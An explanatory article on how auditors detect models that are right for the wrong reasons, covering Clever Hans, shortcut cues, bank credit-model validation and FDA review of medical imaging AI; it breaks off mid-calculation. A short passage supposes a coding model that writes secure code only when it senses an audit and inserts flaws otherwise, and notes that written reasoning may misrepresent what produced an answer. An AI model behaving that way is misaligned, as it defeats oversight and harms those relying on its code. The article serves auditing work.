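# How auditors detect models that are right for the wrong reasons, in banking, medicine and AI

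## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared, in the early 1900s, to do arithmetic, read and name the days of the week by tapping with a hoof. His answers were nearly always correct, but he hadn't worked them out. Machine-learning researchers now use the term "Clever Hans effect" for a model whose decisions are correct on every case anyone has checked, but depend on something that merely accompanied the right answer in those cases. A decision's ground is what it actually depends on, whatever explanation anyone gives for it. Banks, medical regulators and AI laboratories all employ people whose work includes finding models with a bad ground before they make errors.

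Hans belonged to a Mr. von Osten, who had taught him patiently and believed in him. By September 1904, a group of experts that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf had examined the horse and reported no tricks and none of the familiar kinds of unintentional signal. In his book *Clever Hans*, Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst describes the simpler test he tried next, which was to ask the horse questions to which nobody present knew the answer.

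In one series, Hans had to tap the number shown on a card. He was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that fatigue could not explain the failures. Overall, he reported that Hans was right 90–100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when he did not. An apparent exception was that Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but the horse's keeper was standing by and knew those dates.

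Pfungst then looked for the cue. Wearing large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, which stopped it. To confirm this, Pfungst gave the signals deliberately. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

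Some earlier tests had suggested that Hans did not rely on sight. Von Osten thought that the horse heard his silent inner speech, and his own experiment seemed to confirm it. With the sound supposedly blocked, 95% of 20 answers were wrong, and with it unblocked, none of 28 were. Pfungst repeated the procedure, got correct answers even with the sound blocked, and attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Another problem was that an early set of blinders was too small. In 39 of 108 tests with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had managed to peek, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, so visual cues looked irrelevant even though the blinders had only partly removed them.

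### The problem stated formally

The questioner ordinarily knew the answer, so a horse that could calculate would have tapped the same numbers as one that watched the questioner's head. Trained models pose the same problem.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that turns an input (a scan, a loan application, a sentence) into an output (a diagnosis, a score, the next word). Developers train it on examples with known answers, called training data, using a program that adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to those answers, so nobody writes down the rule the network follows. They then measure its accuracy on test data, which are examples kept out of training, to catch a network that has only memorised its examples. Developers often make the two sets by splitting a single collection, so a cue that runs through the collection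 appears in both, and the test does not reveal that the network relies on it. The problem appears under distribution shift, when the cases a model is given differ in kind from those its developers used, as with another hospital, a recession or, in Hans's case, a questioner who had not seen the card.

Suppose *D* is the full range of cases, each with a true label, and two classifiers, *C*₁ and *C*₂, sort these cases into categories. One classifier follows the rule the designers intended. The other follows a different rule and is less accurate over *D* as a whole, but the two give identical answers on a part of *D* called *A*. The cases in *A* are ambiguous data. An auditor who has both classifiers and a supply of cases from *A* must determine which classifier follows the intended rule, without any labelled case on which they differ. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks posed this problem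 in 2024 and called it "discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers". In the hard version, the auditor gets no cases from outside *A*. In a relaxed version, the auditor may look at such cases but does not know their true labels.

It follows directly that no score computed from answers on *A* can help. If a score depends on a classifier only through the pairs (*x*, *C*(*x*)) with *x* in *A*, it comes out the same for *C*₁ and *C*₂, however many million cases go into it. The auditor needs information of another sort, which might come from the model's design, from new or altered inputs, or from the calculations between input and output. (Marks and colleagues took the last route in a small experiment called SHIFT, where a classifier meant to recognise professions had mostly learned gender.)

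Pfungst had an easier task because he could check the answer by looking at the card afterwards. Many models predict future events, so the labels needed to check them do not exist yet. In other cases, people cannot supply the correct labels. A model that reports what is true and one that reports what clever humans believe will agree on every statement that clever humans can judge correctly. The measuring instrument can also be at fault. Suppose one model predicts what a vault's camera will show, and another predicts whether the diamond inside is safe. Their predictions will match until a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing it still in place.

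When two rules fit the training data equally well, the training method determines which one a network learns, and nothing guarantees that it will be the one the designers want. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built an ambiguous data set of five-by-five-pixel images. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule alone could sort the images perfectly. The network learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training from a random state, but they could make it learn the other rule by penalising sensitivity to the corners.

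It is an open question whether an auditor can always tell two mechanisms apart, even with full access to the model. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, discusses a near-counterexample from number theory. Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime picks a random *a* below *n* and passes *n* if *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder on division by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whichever *a* is picked. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor less one) all happen to divide 560, which is quite different from the reason primes pass. This is not a true counterexample because mathematicians now have better tests that distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, but for many years they had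 no efficient alternative to Fermat's test. ARC's post gives perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampered sensors. If there is no efficient way to distinguish two mechanisms, an auditor will not be able to do so efficiently even by looking inside the network.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, each with a yes-or-no diagnosis. One scanner leaves a small mark on its images, and because staff send most of the sick patients to that scanner, the mark matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. One model reads the mark. Another reads the disease and is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the scans divide like this:

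| | Disease reader right | Disease reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mark rule right | 855 | 95 |
| Mark rule wrong | 45 | 5 |

The models disagree on 140 scans (95 + 45), and the mark rule is right on 95 of them. The mark is a shortcut, a cue that goes along with the right answer in the available data but is not a proper basis for it. This auditor is in one respect worse off than the one in the formal problem, where accuracy carries no information about which model is which. An auditor who goes by accuracy here picks the wrong model, and collecting more scans from the same hospital only makes that choice look safer.

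At a second hospital, where the mark is uninformative, the mark rule's accuracy falls to 50% while the disease reader's stays at 90%. On 1,000 scans, again with independent errors, they would disagree 500 times, and the disease reader would be right in 450 of those. A partial shift can also matter. If a fraction *s* of all scans comes from the second hospital, the mark rule's overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45*s*, which drops below the disease reader's 0.90 once *s* passes one ninth. Even at the first hospital, the mark rule's 50 errors all fall on patients whose mark does not match their condition, and the disease reader would have classified 45 of them correctly.

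Ross and colleagues measured such a drop with a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network scored 98% on the training images and 96% on the test images. They then added to a corner of every image a small grey square whose shade encoded the digit in training but was random in the test. Training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%, so anyone who had seen only images in which the shade encoded the digit would have preferred the worse model. A network can also combine rules. In the experiment with coloured pixels, the network used a mixture of both rules across a wide range of settings, so an auditor often has to ask how much a model relies on a cue.

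### Four kinds of wrong ground

Real models have relied on cues like the scanner mark. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts a 2019 case in which an image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on speech data in medicine, cites models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that performed no worse when researchers covered the lungs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in draft guidance on medical devices that models may learn to recognise the images of a particular scanner or clinic, according to MedTech Dive. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that the historical basis is shaky for the well-known story of a military classifier that learned to detect snow or trees instead of tanks.

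A model can rely on a relationship that holds for years and then stops holding. A mortgage model trained on a decade of rising house prices would learn that borrowers seldom default, and it would be right for that whole decade. Searching the data for stray marks would reveal no problem, because the relationship was real while it lasted. This is why the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which American bank regulators issued in April 2026, describes continued monitoring for changes in products, clients and market conditions. Sometimes using the model is what breaks the relationship. Ross and colleagues retell a well-known case in which a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk. They were at lower risk in the records because doctors had given them better care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whose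 care could wait, these patients would have lost the better care that made the prediction true.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a coding model writes secure code when it sees signs that someone will audit the code, and inserts flaws otherwise. Audits it recognises will then find only secure code, so they cannot distinguish it from a model that always writes secure code.

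The remaining kind of fault concerns the reason a model gives. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this "chain of thought" may not reflect what produced the answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines one version of this, "shortcut reasoning", as a case where the written steps look plausible but the answer passes when a hint or loophole is present and fails once the researchers remove it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* warns that training on written reasoning can make models better at sounding careful without making them better at showing their actual computation. A false account can occur alongside any of the other faults or on its own. Von Osten sincerely gave a false account when he credited the horse with hearing his thoughts. Such accounts harm an audit because someone who accepts one stops looking for the real reason.

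### What auditors can see, and when

How much of this an auditor can investigate depends on access. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have the most access when they work at the company that trained the model or when the company has published the model's weights. They can record every intermediate value, change it and rerun the model as often as they like, before or after release, though they seldom have a precise written statement of the intended rule. An FDA reviewer works mainly before a device goes on sale, from a file that the manufacturer compiles. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft, recommends what the file should contain. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), this includes how the manufacturer collected and labelled the data, whether the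 training and test data are independent, and how the device performs on data from different sites. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing the draft a priority for fiscal 2027. Bank validators generally examine a model both before the bank first uses it and while it is in use. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, they should assess the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests, and later compare the model's outputs with what happened. They can easily consult the developers if the bank built the model, but if a vendor built it, they may never see the code, the data or the method.

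## Reviewing a model's design and reading its rule

A bank usually has to decide whether to trust a credit model before any loan made with it has had time to go bad. The model's developers can show good results on old loans, but a model that relies on a shortcut can produce those too. Bank validators therefore also check whether the design is conceptually sound, meaning that the model's assumptions, variables and data are justified for its purpose. If the model is simple enough, they also read the rule it has learned and compare it with what they know about borrowers.

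### What a validator checks

The review starts with a written statement of the model's purpose. A model that ranks applicants for car loans well may be useless for estimating how much the bank would lose in a recession. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

The validator then looks at where the data came from. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so applicants it refused are missing from its records. The records may also cover only good years. For each variable, the validator asks whether the bank would know its value when it decides whether to lend. For example, the number of calls from the collections department predicts default extremely well, but only because staff make those calls after a borrower has stopped paying.

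Next, the validator examines the model's assumptions, such as that future applicants will resemble past ones. The validator can test some of these by refitting the model separately on each year of data. If the weight on income halves from one year to the next, the developers need to explain why anyone should expect it to remain stable in future.

The validator also writes down which way each variable ought to push the prediction, and why, before checking which way it does. This order is best because people can find a plausible reason for almost any result once they have seen it.

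### A scorecard with a wrong sign

A scorecard is a simple credit model that adds and subtracts points for facts about an applicant. Suppose a bank builds one from 100,000 past loans. Everyone starts with 600 points. High debt relative to income costs 80 points, and a missed payment in the past year *adds* 20. Every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, so that

odds of repayment = 160 × 2^((score − 600)/20).

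A score of 520 therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or one default in every 11 loans. The invented figures below fit the scorecard exactly.

| Borrower | Past loans | Defaults | Default rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, no missed payment | 74,060 | 460 | 0.6% | 600 |
| High debt, no missed payment | 17,600 | 1,600 | 9.1% | 520 |
| Low debt, missed payment | 5,778 | 18 | 0.3% | 620 |
| High debt, missed payment | 2,562 | 122 | 4.8% | 540 |

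A common measure of such a model is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This scorecard gets 0.805, which is respectable for a model that uses only two yes-or-no questions, and its predicted default rates are correct for all four groups.

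But a missed payment should be a bad sign. If the bank sets its cut-off at 530, it will refuse an applicant with high debt and a clean record but accept one with the same debt who missed a payment last year, so an applicant could get a loan by paying a bill late.

Suppose the validator pulls some of the paper files and finds that branch staff had lent to people with missed payments only after an interview and with a relative's guarantee. Nobody entered the guarantees in the database. The scorecard has correctly learned that these borrowers seldom defaulted, but it assigns the guarantee's effect to the missed payments.

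The bank now plans to approve loans online, without interviews or guarantees. Suppose that under this policy, a missed payment divides the odds of repayment by four. For applicants with high debt and a missed payment, the true odds are 2.5 to 1, while the scorecard gives 20 to 1. Out of 1,000 such loans, the bank would expect 48 defaults and get 286.

A wrong sign doesn't always mean that a model is broken. When two variables rise and fall together, such as a borrower's total debt and number of loans, the fitting procedure may give one too much weight and the other a negative weight to compensate. This does little harm as long as they keep moving together. The way data is recorded can also flip a sign, for instance if the database enters "unknown" as zero missed payments. Sometimes the validator's expectation was wrong. Validators who investigate a wrong sign usually find the explanation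 in how the data was produced.

### Challenger models

Validators also compare a model with a challenger, a second model that other people build independently for the same task. They look for cases where the two disagree and try to work out which is right.

Suppose a second team builds a scorecard from a credit bureau's records, which cover many lenders that never asked for guarantees. The new scorecard keeps the 80-point penalty for high debt but subtracts 40 points for a missed payment. The two scorecards give different scores to exactly the 8,340 of the 100,000 past borrowers who missed a payment, so the validator can quickly find the problem.

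If the bank only compared the two models on its old loans, however, the challenger would do worse, with an AUC of 0.789 to the original's 0.805. With the same mix of applicants but no guarantees, the challenger would do better, with 0.835 to 0.777. So a challenger is more useful for finding disagreements to investigate than for comparing performance on old data.

The source of the challenger's data also matters. If the second team had used the bank's own loan file, it would probably also have found that missed payments were a good sign. The two models would have agreed, but that would have been little evidence that either was right. A more sophisticated statistical method wouldn't help, because the file would still be missing the guarantees.

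### The asthma rule

In the best-known real case of a wrong sign, mentioned earlier, asthma appeared to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the statistical method behind most credit scorecards.

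The asthma rule appeared in another of the project's models, one that learned rules people could read. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the records because of the treatment they had received, often in intensive care.

The project members decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had spotted. They chose logistic regression and accepted the lower accuracy.

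No test on the hospitals' own past patients would have caught the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. The problem was visible because the rules were readable, and a doctor could see that one of them was absurd as a guide to who needs care.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of readable model, using data on 14,199 patients with 46 variables each. The model has the form

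log-odds of death = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Each *f*ᵢ is a curve for one variable, such as age, and can take any shape that fits the data. Each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of variables that matter in combination, and the researchers limit the number of these. Because the model is just the sum of these terms, a doctor can inspect all of it by looking at a graph of each term, which shows exactly what that term contributes.

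The new model learned that asthma lowered risk, as the old rules had, and also that a history of chest pain did. But anyone could now see these terms, and an expert could remove or redraw one without affecting the others. On this data, the readable model was no less accurate than random forests, a method that averages many decision trees and is hard to read. Its AUC was about 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for random forests.

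Editing the graph to set the asthma term to zero stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the hospital still doesn't know how many asthma patients would die if it sent them home, because hospitals seldom did that. Leaving asthma out of the training data could be worse, because the model might learn the same pattern from a related variable, such as wheezing, where a reviewer is less likely to recognise it.

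### Preventing wrong signs

Developers can also rule out a wrong direction before training. A monotonicity constraint requires that the prediction never moves the wrong way as a chosen variable increases, with all the others held fixed. For predicted risk *r* and number of missed payments *m*, the requirement is that

*r*(*m* + 1, other variables) ≥ *r*(*m*, other variables)

for every possible applicant. In a scorecard, this only means restricting the sign of one weight. In a decision tree, the training program rejects any split that would give a lower risk to the group with more missed payments, and it puts limits on the later branches so that they can't reverse the order. Developers of neural networks can get the same guarantee by forbidding negative weights along the paths from that input to the output, if the functions between the layers never decrease.

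In the scorecard example, a constraint can remove the reward for missed payments, but it can't reveal the true penalty. Fitting the scorecard to the old loans produces a reward, so a program that may not give one will choose the nearest permitted value, zero. The AUC on past loans drops slightly, from 0.805 to 0.797, and nobody gains by paying late. The new scorecard predicts that 8.5% of all high-debt borrowers will default, so it would predict 85 defaults among 1,000 online applicants with high debt and a missed payment, which is better than 48 but still far from 286. To learn the true penalty, the bank needs data on people who borrowed without a guarantee.

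A constraint also leaves the model free to misuse variables it doesn't cover. If applicants with missed payments mostly went to particular branches, the model could pick up the guarantee's effect from the branch code. Someone also has to know the right direction for the constraint. If risk falls and then rises as a variable increases, a constraint in either direction makes the model wrong. Nor would a constraint help with the scanner mark in the earlier example, because the mark shouldn't affect the prediction at all.

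How much a readable model helps also depends on the reader. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a large experiment in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a big mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were ordinary people judging single predictions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a specialist who spends weeks on a scorecard. It does suggest that people who are shown a rule won't necessarily check it, which is a reason to have validators write down the expected signs in advance.

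### When every sign is right

Some bad models would pass a check of their signs. Rajan, Seru and Vig studied one case in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), using data on American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) made between 1997 and 2006. Lenders bundled these loans and sold them to investors. This practice, called securitisation, grew rapidly over the period.

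Investors saw only a few facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A local lender could find out much more, for example whether the borrower's job was secure. A lender who keeps a loan has good reason to use that information, but one who plans to sell the loan is paid according to the facts reported to investors and gains little by turning away a borrower who looks good on those facts.

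An invented example shows what this does to a model. Suppose that, among borrowers with a certain credit score, those with secure jobs default 5% of the time and those with insecure jobs 25%. A careful lender makes 90% of its loans to the first group, so the overall default rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If lenders stop checking and the groups become equal in size, the rate rises to 15%. The credit scores haven't changed, and neither has the risk of any particular borrower. In symbols, with *x* for the reported facts and *u* for the unreported ones,

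P(default | *x*) = Σ P(default | *x*, *u*) × P(*u* | *x*), summed over *u*.

A model built on reported facts estimates the left-hand side. Its accuracy depends on the last factor, which the lenders controlled.

Rajan and colleagues found evidence of this in interest rates. As securitisation grew, lenders came to set rates using only the information they reported to investors, and a loan's rate became a worse predictor of whether the borrower would default. The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from low-securitisation years and applied it to loans from high-securitisation years. It predicted too few defaults, and it did worst for borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most, such as those with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of their houses.

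Falling house prices also caused many defaults late in the period, and people with large loans relative to the value of their houses were especially vulnerable, so the pattern of errors alone might leave some doubt about the cause. The change in interest rates is harder to attribute to falling prices, because lenders set the rates before anyone defaulted.

A validator might have caught the problem in advance by asking what information lenders had that the model lacked, and whether they would still use it once they were selling nearly every loan. Asking this requires some knowledge of the business and of how people in it get paid, but no statistics. Checking the signs of the model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because a low credit score did mean a higher risk both before and after the change. Tests on held-out loans from the early years would also have looked fine.

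### What regulators ask of banks

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks of models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

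SR 26-2 keeps the main parts of validation from the 2011 guidance: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis (comparing predictions with what happened) and ongoing monitoring. It also keeps the principle of effective challenge, or critical review by experts who know enough to find the faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Without that standing, the validator who found the guarantees might report the problem clearly and the bank might still launch the scorecard.

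The Federal Reserve guidance says that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than assessing the theory. Interpretability measures include attribution scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. A bank with an urgent need may start using a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as limiting what the model is used for. The agencies also ask banks to consider risks that several models share through common data or assumptions, the same weakness that makes a challenger built on the same loan file uninformative.

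The new guidance isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for ignoring it, although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the OCC and the Federal Reserve set no size threshold in 2011, but the agencies now expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

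The new guidance covers other kinds of AI model but excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. In her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said they were excluded because supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and because fast-changing technology may need a different approach. As a result, the guidance for checking models' rules doesn't cover the models whose rules are hardest to read.

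In April, the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds, "in the near future". The consultancy CRA still described the request as planned on 9 July, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

On 4 November the OCC announced *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI of all kinds. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and suggests matching the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do. By that standard, a simple program that can move money may need more attention than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super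 Intelligence* (2026), examiners may find some principles of model risk management instructive for these systems, but the framework sets no enforceable standards.

British regulators expect more of the banks they cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, whereas the American guidance applies mainly according to a bank's size. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a model's weaknesses. The PRA expects a named senior manager to be accountable for the whole framework. The principles also apply to AI models,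 and banks may consider how hard a model is to explain when they rate its complexity.

A strict requirement to explain every model may also keep banks from using better ones. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note that existing rules address explainability only in general terms, and often only implicitly. According to a commentary on the paper by the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch, these rules, applied strictly, effectively prohibit the most advanced models, some of which might manage risk better than the permitted ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that are hard to explain if they perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. An internal chatbot would need less explaining than a system that makes decisions about customers. For models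 that determine a bank's capital, they suggest that regulators could allow complex AI only for certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

This is a reasonable compromise if the better performance is real, but the wrong scorecard also outperformed its challenger on the data the bank had. A regulator who accepts performance in place of an explanation needs to know where that performance was measured and whether the conditions there will last.

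### Where design review breaks down

Design review works best when someone knows roughly what the right rule looks like. The validator in the scorecard example knew that missed payments are a bad sign, and the doctors knew about asthma. But suppose a lender finds that applicants who fill in the form on a phone late at night default more often. Nobody has a well-founded theory of how large that effect should be, or whether it will persist after the website next changes. The validator can compare the model with others, but if they all learned from the same applicants, they may all have learned the same coincidental pattern.

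Vendor secrecy is a more ordinary obstacle, because a bank that hasn't seen the training data can't check for guarantees that nobody recorded. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, the bank should still try to understand the vendor's design and development data, and monitor the results. It should also document and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its own business. In practice, it may have to rely on the vendor's description and what it can learn by running its own cases through the model. The agencies are revising the rules for vendor relationships, and the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include proposed guidance on third-party risk from 11 September.

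Size also limits this kind of review. A person can study 46 graphs in an afternoon, but in the same paper, Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model with nearly 4,000 variables to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor could still understand each term's graph, but hardly anyone would look at all of them, and an odd one could easily go unnoticed.

A large neural network is even harder to review, less because of how many weights it has than because of what they represent. A validator knows that a missed payment should lower a credit score. But the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray, or one weight among billions in a language model, has no correct direction of effect, so the validator has no list of expected signs to check the network against.

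## Testing on new hospitals and patient groups

Medical device reviewers depend more on tests than bank validators do. They ask how a device performs on patients whose data wasn't used to develop it, ideally at hospitals that weren't involved either, and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. External validation, which means testing on data from other places or times, can catch a shortcut that nobody suspected, because a cue that is correlated with the disease at one hospital may not be at another.

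### What a reviewer asks for

A submission to the FDA starts with the device's intended use: what it does, for which patients, and who acts on its output. The intended use determines what counts as a fair test. For example, software that moves urgent X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list needs testing on untreated patients, while software that checks whether a treatment worked needs testing on treated ones. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

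The reviewer also checks that the test data are independent of the training data. Dividing a collection of X-rays at random isn't enough, because one patient may have had several. If five of a patient's X-rays go into training and the sixth into the test, the network may recognise the patient's pacemaker and repeat the diagnosis it learned. Dividing by patient prevents this, and dividing by hospital also deals with cues shared by all of one hospital's X-rays. The test data also become less independent when a team looks at its test results, adjusts the model and tests again, because it has begun fitting the model to the test.

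Under the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, manufacturers should show that the patients in their data resemble those who will use the device. They should report results separately for subgroups, such as women, older patients or people scanned on a particular machine, and give the statistical uncertainty of each figure.

The guidance was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the FDA moved it up its list of priorities. A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on its "B-list" of documents to publish if resources permit. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* that the American Medical Association had urged the agency to finish it.

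### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested how well neural networks trained at some hospitals detect pneumonia at others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained the networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested each one on new patients from the same source and on patients from elsewhere.

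Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai collection, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Its AUC is

AUC = ½ × (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86.

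Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. Many published models would be glad of that figure, and this rule contains no medicine at all.

A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. When the researchers scored the same network on one hospital's images at a time, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUC was roughly 0.8 at Mount Sinai and 0.73 at NIH.

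Zech and colleagues trained another network only to name the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. This proved that the images contained enough information to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia models used it. To test that, they resampled the training images so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, or so that one had ten times the other's. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. With a tenfold difference in either direction, its internal score rose, but its Indiana score did not. Since the resampled sets differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital, this is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a cue. Other researchers later found a similar weakness in models for detecting COVID-19.

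External validation didn't always show a drop in performance. The network trained only on NIH images did about as well in Indiana as on new NIH patients, but clearly worse at Mount Sinai. An auditor who had tested it only in Indiana would have passed it. Indiana was also a weak test because only about 38 of its 3,807 X-rays (1.0%) showed pneumonia.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A lung can collapse when air escapes into the space around it, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. Hospital archives contain many X-rays taken with the drain in place, so a network can find a lot of collapsed lungs by detecting the drain. But a detector is most useful for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed, and they don't have a drain.

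In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined the errors of a network trained on the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. They noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed were disproportionately ones without drains. A radiologist then recorded which test images of collapsed lungs showed a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without.

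If a share *p* of the collapsed lungs have drains, and the researchers compare both groups with the same images of normal lungs, then

overall AUC = 0.94*p* + 0.77(1 − *p*).

A developer could therefore raise the headline figure by adding more treated patients to the test set, without improving the network.

Splitting the results exposes the shortcut because it picks out the cases where the two rules disagree:

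| | Drain visible | No drain visible |
|---|---|---|
| Lung collapsed | Both rules say yes | Lung rule says yes, drain rule says no |
| Lung not collapsed | Lung rule says no, drain rule says yes | Both rules say no |

The top-left and bottom-right boxes contain ambiguous cases, and a test set drawn from an archive may consist mostly of them. The top-right box contains the untreated collapses. An auditor could also test the network on the bottom-left box, which contains patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have the drain in. A network that relies on drains will raise false alarms there.

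The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains, because untreated collapses might be smaller on average and harder for anyone to see. To check, auditors could have radiologists read both groups. If the radiologists did equally well on both, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the gap.

Reporting results by sex and age, as manufacturers usually do, would not have revealed this problem, because each of those groups includes patients with and without drains. The original labels didn't record drains, so the radiologist had to go back to the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" when the labels don't distinguish groups within a category that differ in medically important ways. They suggest that developers list plausible groups in advance, look for patterns in the errors, and use software to find clusters of similar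 images on which the network does badly. A reviewer might also have found this problem by considering the intended use, because if the software is for undiagnosed patients, most of the images with drains don't belong in the test.

### How small groups hide failures

A subgroup analysis can only reveal a problem if the subgroup is large enough. Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 90%, which means it catches 90% of the patients who have the disease, and the test includes 40 diseased patients from some subgroup. The usual 95% margin of error is

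1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40) ≈ 0.093,

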